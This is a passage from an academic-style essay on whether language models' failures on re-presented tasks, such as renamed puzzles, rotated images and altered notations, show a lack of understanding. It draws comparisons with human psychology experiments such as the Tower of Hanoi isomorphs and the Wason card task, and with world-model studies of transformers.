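Claim B is that models fail on rewritten tasks which people treat as the same. This assumes that people can carry a task from one presentation to another, but often they can't. Most people can multiply 73 by 27 on paper, but few could multiply LXXIII by XXVII without converting the Roman numerals first. Psychologists have studied such cases for more than half a century and found people less flexible than the claim assumes.

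### Monsters and globes

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves three disks of different sizes, one at a time, between three pegs to reach a given arrangement. John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote this puzzle as stories about three monsters and three globes. In the "Move" version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In the "Change" version, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size.

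| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| A peg | A monster | A globe size |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | A monster can pass on only the largest globe it holds | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| No disk may go on top of a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster that holds a larger one | No globe may change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

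The order of sizes is reversed, so the largest globe or monster corresponds to the smallest disk. Otherwise the versions match exactly. In each version, three items can each be in one of three places, which gives $3^3 = 27$ positions, with the same legal moves between them.

*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that people took about twice as long to solve the Change problem as the Move problem. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks. The averages usually given for this ratio are 29.39 and 1.83 minutes, but they vary a good deal between groups. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) credits the half-hour average to an earlier study by Hayes and Simon and gives 14 minutes for one group in the 1985 paper. Lewis and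 Spoor's own six students averaged 42 minutes with pencil and paper.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to the load on memory. To check a move in the Move problem, a player often has to compare globes held by different monsters while keeping one in mind. In the Change problem, the player must first imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another. Their computer model of a solver could hold about five items in memory at once. The two main rules of the Change problem initially took up four and five of those five places, and practice could reduce each rule to one.

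People's moves fit this account. At first, they spent a long time making slow moves that got them no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished in about a minute in every version. The presentation therefore mattered mostly while they were learning to apply the rules.

A change of medium could help with one version of the puzzle and hinder with another. Lewis and Spoor let twenty students solve the puzzles by clicking on a screen. The students solved the Change problem in about half the time taken by the six who used pencil and paper, perhaps because they no longer had to imagine objects changing size. With the original disks, they were slower and averaged more than 40 moves on a puzzle that can be solved in seven, compared with 10.5 on paper.

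Simple renaming seems to matter much less. In another classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Several experimenters in the 1970s replaced them with elves and men, or other pairs of creatures, and found no measurable change in people's solution times or moves. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to the planning problems with random names, and their results favour people. But the renaming was milder, because "elf" is easier to keep in mind than "k2" and the rest of the story stayed in ordinary English.

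### Noticing the connection

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a problem about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first had people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. He splits his army into small groups, which approach along different roads and attack together.

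Pedone (2001) summarises these experiments and their successors. About 10% of people found the solution without any story, and about 30% found it after reading about the general. Roughly another 50% had read what they needed but found the solution only when the experimenter told them to use the story. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found a significant benefit from the hint.

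Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people use an analogy unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different domains and look different. In one experiment, a story no longer helped people solve a problem after a six-minute delay and a change of setting between the two. Surface similarity can also mislead people. Students who had learned probability methods from examples about dice or exam scores often chose a method because its example had the same subject as the new problem, even when the method did not fit. Physics novices likewise sort problems by whether they contain pulleys or slopes, while experts sort them by the principle that solves them. Courses in mathematical problem-solving moved students towards sorting problems as experts do, so training accounts for at least part of this difference.

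The fortress and the tumour correspond only loosely, but people also miss exact correspondences. Fansher, in work on the Tower of Hanoi, cites findings that people who have learned an abstract strategy for one problem often cannot solve an isomorphic one. But noticing a connection with an earlier problem is different from solving a problem whose rules are all on the page, and a model given a renamed planning task doesn't need to remember any other task. The radiation results are therefore evidence against the idea that people reliably see when two tasks are the same, but they don't excuse the model's failure.

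### Cards, faces and rotated blocks

People can reason badly even when they have all the information they need. In the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards need to be turned over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Typically about one person in ten gets this right.

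In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a drinking-age version of the Wason selection task. Each card stood for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose to turn over the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved a version with letters and numbers. Both rules have the form "if $P$, then $Q$", and in both versions the correct cards are $P$ and not-$Q$.

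The cards in the two versions match one to one, but it is debatable whether the tasks are equivalent. In the abstract version people judge whether a rule is true, while in the drinking version they take the rule as given and look for anyone who might be breaking it. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak reported in 1985 that people also did much better with an unfamiliar, abstract rule if it concerned an action that requires permission, so knowing about bars does not fully explain the difference. Some of it may come from a change of task, as with addition in base 9.

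People also have trouble with simple symmetry transformations. Robert Yin found in 1969 that turning pictures upside down made faces much harder to recognise, but had far less effect on recognising houses and aeroplanes. A network that is invariant under quarter-turns gives the same answer either way up. The most natural explanation is that people have had little practice with upside-down faces, since they see nearly all faces upright. The same explanation applies to image models that have had little training on other orientations.

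With other objects, people succeed but need more time. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of drawings of solid shapes made of cubes and asked whether the two shapes were the same or mirror images. For matching shapes, the response time rose in a straight line with the angle $\theta$ between them, roughly

$$T(\theta) \approx 1 + \frac{\theta}{60} \ \text{seconds},$$

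with $\theta$ in degrees, so a half-turn took about four seconds or somewhat more. Turning the drawing in its own plane was no quicker than turning the object in depth, whereas for the Siamese networks that Khazoum and colleagues tested on new shapes, this difference separated success from chance. An experimenter who recorded only Shepard and Metzler's error rates would conclude that people are close to invariant under rotation. One who allowed two seconds per pair would conclude that they fail at large angles.

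### Which changes people learn to ignore

People can ignore a rotation in some media but not in others. In *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts*, participants watched a star appear at four places on a four-by-four grid and learned to sort such sequences into three categories. Each category had its own sequence of directions, such as up and right, then left, then down and right. Other participants learned equivalent sequences in which each step changed two features of a sound, such as pitch and modulation, or of a shape, such as colour and spikiness. The researchers then rotated the steps. A quarter-turn changes the example to up and left, then down, then up and right.

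| What the steps changed | Preparation | People who generalised to rotated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | None | 35 of 41 |
| Features of a sound | None | 0 of 26 |
| Features of a shape | None | 0 of 38 |
| Features of a sound | Practice with positions, then matching sounds to positions | 29 of 37 |
| Features of a shape | Practice with positions, then matching shapes to positions | 36 of 40 |

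These counts leave out people whose answers fitted no strategy better than guessing, including 24 of the 50 in the first sound group. The people who failed to generalise had found a shortcut based on one feature, such as whether the shape became more or less spiky. This shortcut sorted every training sequence correctly but gave wrong answers once the sequence turned. Image classifiers that rely on texture do well in training and badly elsewhere for a similar reason.

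The groups with preparation had also seen sequences turned by 90 degrees during training, which made the shortcut useless. Seeing these sequences was not enough to teach people to generalise, since 37 of 50 people ended up guessing in a control group that had the same training but had matched sounds to visual features instead of positions. Learning where each sound belonged on a grid evidently let people apply a spatial skill they already had, much as the magic square lets a player of number scrabble use what they know about noughts and crosses.

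Visual practice also transfers more easily in some directions than in others. *The asymmetric transfers of visual perceptual learning* compared three judgements: whether a line is straight, whether two lines are parallel, and which of two lines is turned further clockwise. Geometers rank such properties by the transformations that preserve them. A straight line stays straight in any perspective view. Parallel lines stay parallel under stretching and shearing but not in perspective, which is why railway tracks seem to meet. The angle between two lines generally changes even under stretching. In groups of about fifteen people, practice with angles improved all three judgements, practice with parallel lines improved the judgements of parallelism and straightness, and practice with straightness improved only the judgement of straightness. Neural networks trained on the same judgements showed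 a similar asymmetry.

One reviewer of the study's first version doubted that the results would hold for more varied pictures. Another proposed a simpler explanation, that people can judge whether a line is straight without estimating its orientation, and so get no practice at estimating it. The researchers replied that this could not explain why practice with straightness failed to help with parallel lines. They agreed that they had overstated how far the networks explained the mechanism. Because its materials were so narrow, the study is modest evidence that human transfer follows geometry in general, and better evidence that people can learn something about a picture without being able to use it in a closely related judgement.

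### Hints, practice and written steps

A hint removes much of this inflexibility. Telling people to use the general's story raised the success rate from about 30% to about 80%, although the hint gave no information about rays or tumours. Similarly, when people solved two closely matching river-crossing puzzles within half an hour, the first helped them with the second only if someone told them how the two were related. But some people who know that two problems correspond still have trouble working out which parts go together.

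People also adapt quickly to new names in practical work. Mark Singley and John Anderson trained people on a text editor for six hours, then moved them to another that differed only in which keys gave which commands. The trained users began well ahead of beginners but were less fluent than they had been with the old keys.

Feedback lets people correct a faulty translation. A player who made an illegal move in the monster problems had to take it back and reread the rule, which made errors rarer. How well people monitor themselves depends on expertise. Mathematicians working on unfamiliar problems commented on their progress about once a minute, while students often pursued one approach for ten or twenty minutes without asking whether it was working.

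Language models benefit from some of the same help. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the one about the general, the model found the converging-rays solution only after they prompted it to consider the earlier stories. This resembles the human result, but the problem and its solution are in many psychology textbooks, so the model may have remembered them. GPT-4 failed in a similar way with the turned compass. It could state the new directions but did not use them reliably.

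The help given to models and to people is not always comparable. The worked examples that helped GPT-4 add in base 9 showed the whole procedure, whereas people given the hint about the general were only told where to look. Room to reason is a closer parallel. Models that could reason for 512 tokens nearly closed the gap on the kinship problems with invented words, and the people who solved the monster problems also needed many extra steps before the unfamiliar version became as easy as the familiar one.

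### Content effects in people and models

A content effect is a difference in reasoning caused by what a problem is about when its logical form stays the same. People show content effects on the selection task and when judging arguments such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, which becomes obvious when "cats" replaces "roses". People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion.

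In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with several large language models on simple inferences, arguments like the one about roses, and the selection task. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logic. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond. But on the selection task, people did much worse than the larger models and made different kinds of error.

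Later comparisons also found that models partly resemble people. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues reported in 2024 that, on arguments with two premises, larger models were more logical than both smaller models and people. Even the largest made some typically human mistakes, such as being swayed by the order of the terms. In the same year, S. M. Seals and Valerie Shalin tested models on problems like Wason's and found that changes of content and format affected them differently from people. A similar overall effect can therefore have different causes. A model may have learned people's biases from their writing, or it may have developed its own because believable statements are common in text.

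These findings weaken one common argument from Claim B to Claim C, the claim that such failures show a lack of understanding. If any effect of content on a reasoner's answers showed that the reasoner did not understand "if", then most people who take Wason's test would not understand the word either. A critic can still argue from the size of the effect or the kinds of error, but that argument needs human results for comparison.

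### What a fair comparison needs

Many comparisons between people and models give them different tests. A fair test would give both the same instructions, answer format and practice during the experiment. In one study of shape and texture, people knew which of the two to name and the networks did not. With the ARC puzzles, people coloured in a grid, while models had to write out digits. The people who sorted sequences of stars first had 120 training trials with feedback, far more than the handful of examples in a typical prompt. Experience from before the experiment is impossible to match, because a model may have read thousands of published puzzles.

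Time is probably the most important condition, because it determines whether difficulty shows up as delay or as error. In the Tower of Hanoi studies, people usually continued until they reached the goal, so the harder versions took them minutes longer. With a five-minute limit, many would have solved the original problem but failed the Change problem, and the experimenter would have reported a large accuracy gap. Tests that make a model answer at once, or stop it after a fixed number of tokens, impose a similar limit. Minutes can't be converted into tokens, but an experimenter can test both people and models under tight and generous limits and see whether the gap closes.

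Lewis and Mitchell's experiments with letter strings and digit matrices come closest to these standards, because people and models attempted the same problems in both presentations. The GPT models did worse when the simplest letter-string problems used an unfamiliar alphabet or when the blank in a matrix was moved, but people did not. However, those models are old, and the planning studies that tested newer models did not include people.

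The evidence supports a narrower contrast between people and models than Claim B suggests. People also take shortcuts, depend on familiar content and overlook correspondences until someone mentions them, and thoroughly reformulating a problem can slow them down sixteenfold. They seem to cope better than older language models when a problem stays complete and only its labels or layout change. It is unknown whether they also cope better than the best reasoning models. Testing this would require giving people the random-name planning tasks, with pencil, paper and plenty of time.

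## Does robustness to new presentations show understanding?

Claim C, that models' failures on rewritten tasks show a lack of understanding, needs an argument, because a wrong answer alone shows only that something went wrong between the question and the reply. The usual argument has four steps:

1. To understand a task is to grasp its structure.
2. Whoever grasps the structure succeeds however the task is presented.
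3. The model fails under some re-representation.
4. So the model does not understand the task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. People also argue the converse, that a model which succeeds in every presentation must understand the task. The premises do not support this, because even if every model that grasps the structure succeeds, a model that does not grasp it might succeed too.

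### What there is to grasp

The first premise treats understanding as a match between something in the solver and the structure of the task. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions for such a match from the philosophical literature. The system's internal states must correspond to the parts of its environment and their relations, and the system must use this correspondence when it acts. Experimenters can test both conditions, but the conditions don't specify which structure counts. A good player of number scrabble may never notice that the digits can be arranged in a magic square. She understands the game by any ordinary standard, yet she has missed a structure that would make it much easier.

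Other philosophers treat understanding as a group of abilities. Wittgenstein compared the word "understand" with "can", and Alison Hills has argued that someone who understands why something is true can explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. Abilities come in degrees, so a pupil who can add fractions on paper but not in a recipe partly understands fractions. The four-step argument doesn't allow for partial understanding.

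Pashby connects the kinship results to Robert Brandom's view that the content of a word lies in the inferences it supports. A familiar word such as "sibling" has many learned connections with other words, and a one-sentence definition of "wug" does not recreate them. On this view, a model that has trouble with "wug" may understand families well but have a poor grasp of the new word.

John Searle would reject both arguments. In 1980 he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Anyone who agrees will not accept a model's score in any presentation as evidence that it understands.

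### Competence and performance

The second premise, that whoever grasps the structure always succeeds, is the weakest. Following Noam Chomsky, linguists distinguish competence from performance, because a speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows its grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's error may reflect the test conditions, and that a fair comparison should put similar limits on both or give each a version of the task that suits it. A model may also misread a problem and then reason soundly about what it read, as o3 apparently did with some coloured grids.

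However, a model's defenders can use this distinction to excuse any failure, by claiming that the model has the competence but something got in the way. This claim needs independent evidence, either from inside the model or from a change of conditions that restores success without giving away the answer.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 language models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. Models typically counted correctly up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. One leading model could count to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§), whereas a counter that worked on abstract items would do equally well with any symbols. Extra reasoning did not generally help. In 77 models tested with reasoning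 on and off, the median change was zero, although reasoning typically used more than 200 times as many tokens.

Dai and Fan then examined six open models, using a linear formula to estimate the running count from each network's internal activity. Beyond the length at which the models' answers went wrong, the estimate from early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. Some information about the count was therefore present in early layers but did not reach the answer. But the formula could not recover the exact count from any layer they examined, so the results only weakly support the idea that the models had counted correctly and then misreported the result.

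Even the third premise, that the model failed, can be false, as it was when a strict parser rejected Mistral Small 4's correct sums.

### How much a failure shows

If the argument were sound, most people's failure on Wason's card task would show that they do not understand "if". A better argument treats a failure as evidence and asks how often someone who does understand would fail in the same way. Let $U$ mean that the solver understands and $F$ that it fails in the new presentation. Bayes' rule gives

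$$\frac{P(\text{not } U \mid F)}{P(U \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid \text{not } U)}{P(F \mid U)} \times \frac{P(\text{not } U)}{P(U)}.$$

The strict argument, that one failure proves a lack of understanding, holds only if $P(F \mid U)$, the probability of failing despite understanding, is 0. About nine in ten people fail Wason's card task, and nearly all of them presumably understand "if", so there $P(F \mid U)$ is about 0.9. Since $P(F \mid \text{not } U)$ cannot exceed 1, a failure multiplies the odds against understanding by at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence. Failure would be much stronger evidence of a gap in understanding if someone solved the river-crossing puzzle with missionaries but failed it with elves, because that substitution made no measurable difference to people.

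Nobody knows $P(F \mid U)$ for models, because estimating it would require agreed examples of models that understand. Human results may be a poor substitute, because a model that understood a task might have different weaknesses from a person.

Despite these objections, robustness can still support a comparative claim. If two solvers do equally well on the ordinary version of a task and work under the same conditions, there is better evidence that the one whose accuracy changes less across presentations has grasped what the presentations share. Dai and Fan tested how far 16 models could count, using eleven combinations of symbols and separators. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in how far they could count (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between the combinations accounted for 6%. Among the six open models, whose limits were much closer together, the figures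 were 39% and 30%. The choice of presentation may therefore matter much more when the models being compared are close in ability.

### From robust success to a causal model

Success under many different conditions seems harder to explain than a high score on one test. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, formalise this idea as a theorem. They describe an environment as a set of variables, some of which cause others. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility $U$, which measures how well it did. A shift $\sigma$ is an intervention on the variables, such as fixing one of them at some value. The agent knows which shift has occurred and responds with a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*_\sigma$.

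Suppose that the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ for every shift in a large set $\Sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma.$$

Then anyone who knows the agent's policies and the utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. If $P$ stands for the true probabilities and $P'$ for the reconstructed ones,

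$$|P'(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $\text{pa}_i$ are the direct causes of the variable $v_i$. The permitted error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. With invented numbers, suppose that operating on an ill patient gains 3 units of utility and operating on a healthy one loses 1. The patients on the new ward have all taken a drug, and a share $q$ of them are still ill. The doctor learns that her next patient comes from this ward with probability $p$, and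 otherwise from a group who are certainly healthy. The expected gain from operating is

$$p\,[3q - (1-q)] - (1-p) = 4pq - 1.$$

A perfect doctor therefore starts to operate when $p$ passes $1/(4q)$. If she switches at $p = 1/2$, then $q$ must be $1/2$, so someone who sees only her decisions can work out how often the drug fails. If $q$ is below a quarter, they can still work this out by mixing in patients who are certainly ill. Repeating this for other interventions gradually reveals which variables affect which, and by how much.

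### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem has demanding conditions. The set $\Sigma$ contains every mixture of a broad class of interventions on all the variables, including those the agent cannot observe. The best policy must depend on the environment. The agent's decision must also not change the environment in ways that affect its utility, which rules out most games and robotics. Richens and Everitt think they could relax this last condition. The theorem also has exceptions for certain finely balanced environments.

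No finite test can establish these conditions. The probability $p$ in the doctor's case can take infinitely many values, and a benchmark covers only some of them. Benchmarks usually report an average score, which can hide very poor performance on a few shifts, but the theorem requires low regret on every shift. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but their proof does not cover that case.

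The theorem is also of little help with new notations. It covers shifts that change the values or probabilities of a fixed set of variables, such as moving an object in a picture. Richens and Everitt say that shifts that change the set of variables itself do not fit naturally, and turning a scan into a sentence seems to be one of these. A theorist could add a variable for the notation, but it would cover only the notations that someone had thought to list.

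Richens and Everitt also use "learned" in a special sense. An agent has learned a causal model if its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that anyone could answer the same causal questions with either. The agent need not contain anything that looks like a causal model or consult one when it decides. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", a word they put in quotation marks and define as having learned a causal model in this sense.

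### Memory and look-up tables

A model may succeed across presentations because it was trained on them, which partly explains CLIP's success with sketches. It may also recognise a familiar problem under new names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban, and such success does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar structure. Pashby points out that equal accuracy in two presentations does not prove that a model uses the same procedure for both.

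In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of relying on memory, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. It would seem intelligent from the outside, but Block argued that it had no intelligence at all, because its designers had done all the thinking.

No real model could be a table of this kind. If a planning problem contains ten names and each could be any of 1,000 words, the problem has about $10^{30}$ versions, far too many to store. But a much smaller machine could handle renaming. It could replace the first name in a problem with "A", the second with "B" and so on, then look up the result in a table with one entry per problem. This machine would solve every renamed version of the problems in its table, but no other problems. Testing with random names therefore rules out memory of the exact wording, but ruling out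 memory of the solutions requires new problems. Corrêa and colleagues generated new planning tasks as well as renaming them, so their results are better evidence than results on renamed textbook puzzles would be.

The theorem does not answer Block's objection that a system can contain all the relevant information without understanding it. A table that listed a good decision for every shift would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could reconstruct the causal model from it. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. If he is right, researchers have to examine a learned model's internal workings as well as its scores.

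### Taxi routes without a map

Systems can also make good predictions with very little understanding. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

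Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, north-east, east. One network learned from near-shortest routes and another of the same size learned from random walks. Both usually produced valid routes for new pairs of starts and destinations. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of valid journeys.

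| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns forced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly shortest routes | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network allowed the same onward routes after two different journeys that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on nearly shortest routes scored 0.05 and the one trained on wandering scored 0.50. When they drew the map implied by the journeys of the network trained on wandering, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct journeys with random errors added at the same rate as the network's gave a much more accurate map. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips by a network with a good map.

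Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activity of the network trained on wandering and came to the opposite conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity, in effect moving the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network contained the map and used it, so it met both conditions for a structural match.

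They trace most of the errors to the network losing track of which intersection it has reached. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long journey, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can replace it. This happened more often in the test because the start and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already limited its test journeys to the range of distances used in training, so that failures of long-range planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map.

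When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This is the best evidence here against the premise that a system that grasps the structure always succeeds. But more than a quarter of the detoured journeys still failed, so the network may have other problems besides losing track of its position.

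The original conclusion holds for the network trained on nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 17.1% of its intersections reliably, and it completed 0.2% of the detoured journeys. Without detours, it had performed almost as well as the network trained on wandering routes. The difference came from the training routes, since wandering routes show a network many ways to reach and leave each intersection.

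### Planets without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the laws behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on the gravitational forces at a small share of the points and examined how it filled in the rest. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should arrive at

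$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five sets of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law when Vafa and colleagues used a comparison model that had access to the true masses, velocities and positions. They concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task.

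Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame choices made before training. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together, and never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training. Their networks learned a coherent model of the orbits, but which model depended on how many past positions they were given.

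With 100 past positions, a network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, which matches Kepler's description of an orbit. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two are enough because Newton's law gives the acceleration at each point, so that over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec{r}_t}{\|\vec{r}_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

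where $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant.

The networks with the longer context made better predictions, so choosing a model by accuracy would have meant choosing one that represented the forces less well. It seems unfair to call that model wrong, because the planets in this simulation do move in ellipses. Whether it understands planetary motion depends on whether understanding means predicting where a planet will go or representing what makes it move.

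Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of the law, much as the designers of equivariant networks know the symmetry in advance. They also measured whether the force could be read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network would apply the law to a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations. Their reply explains well why forces were missing from the first network, but it does not yet show that the second would pass the test the first one failed.

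### Correct definitions and poor use

A person who explains a concept correctly can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this may not be true of models. They point out that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few well-chosen questions will expose it.

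To make this exact, they define an interpretation $f$ as a function that marks each definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f \in \mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

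A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but $f \ne f^*$. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they often made mistakes when classifying examples, writing their own or editing existing ones. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then correctly classified that line as not rhyming.

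The published failure rates are 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The paper doubles the classification error rate so that guessing gives a rate of 1; the actual error rate was about 0.28. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, lists 0.28 for classification and 0.20 for each of the other two. The paper describes doubling only for classification, so it is unclear why the other two figures differ.

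The post's author accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, but objects that the study did not test people. This objection is serious because a definition is a keystone only if every person who can give it can also use the concept. Results from Wason's card task suggest that people can know a rule and still apply it badly. The author still doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time, which seems a reasonable guess.

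The models also contradicted themselves, and this finding depends less on a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example of a concept and then asked them whether the example fit the concept. A model with a strange but consistent idea of a haiku would accept its own haikus, but the models often rejected theirs. Only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model. It had the lowest failure rate at classification but tied for the highest at editing, so the study doesn't clearly show whether reasoning helps.

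These failures weaken the argument from success, because they show that a model can define a concept correctly and still use it badly. They do not support Claim B, that models fail when a task is merely presented differently, because defining a concept and using it are different tasks.

### Chollet's efficiency test

When François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and other details, his measure has the form

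$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

A chess program that needed millions of games to become strong is highly skilled, but that is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense. By the same reasoning, a model that copes with new names after training on thousands of renamed problems deserves less credit than one that adapts after a few examples. GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after sixteen worked examples would count in its favour. Block's table would get almost no credit, because its designers supplied every answer in advance.

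The measure is hard to apply. Chollet's full definition uses the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can compute. Outsiders also cannot estimate a model's experience without details of its training data, and the count of actions in ARC-AGI-3 covers only experience within the game. Prior knowledge is hard to compare too, since people have evolved some innate grasp of objects and space.

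Efficiency in learning is also different from understanding. A pupil who took ten years to master calculus may understand it as well as one who took a year. Chollet was defining intelligence, so this is no objection to his project, but it counts against using his measure to settle Claim C.

Ranking systems by skill may also give a different order from ranking them by efficiency. VARC is an image model that Hu and colleagues trained only on ARC data. On the tasks that Mondorf and colleagues generated, it got 20.8% of the test grids right when the task was about a property or relation, such as "above and below", and 14.4% when it was about an action. Qwen3.5-27B, a language model trained on far more data, got 66.0% and 60.9%. Qwen is more skilled on these tasks, but nobody has measured whether it made better use of its experience.

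## What people infer from seeing a model succeed

A weaker form of Claim C is that models do not generalise in the way people assume. This could be true even of a model that understood a great deal, because it concerns whether the model's abilities match its users' expectations. Researchers can therefore test it without settling what understanding is, by showing people some of a model's answers and asking what else they think the model can do.

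People's expectations of a model come from their experience with other people. A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation doesn't check whether the pupil can add. Hardly anyone learns algebra without arithmetic, and Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. One hard success is good evidence about a person's easier skills. It is equally good evidence about a model only if the model's skills are correlated in the same way, and nothing in its training ensures that they are.

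People seem to assume that a model that succeeds at one task will succeed at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

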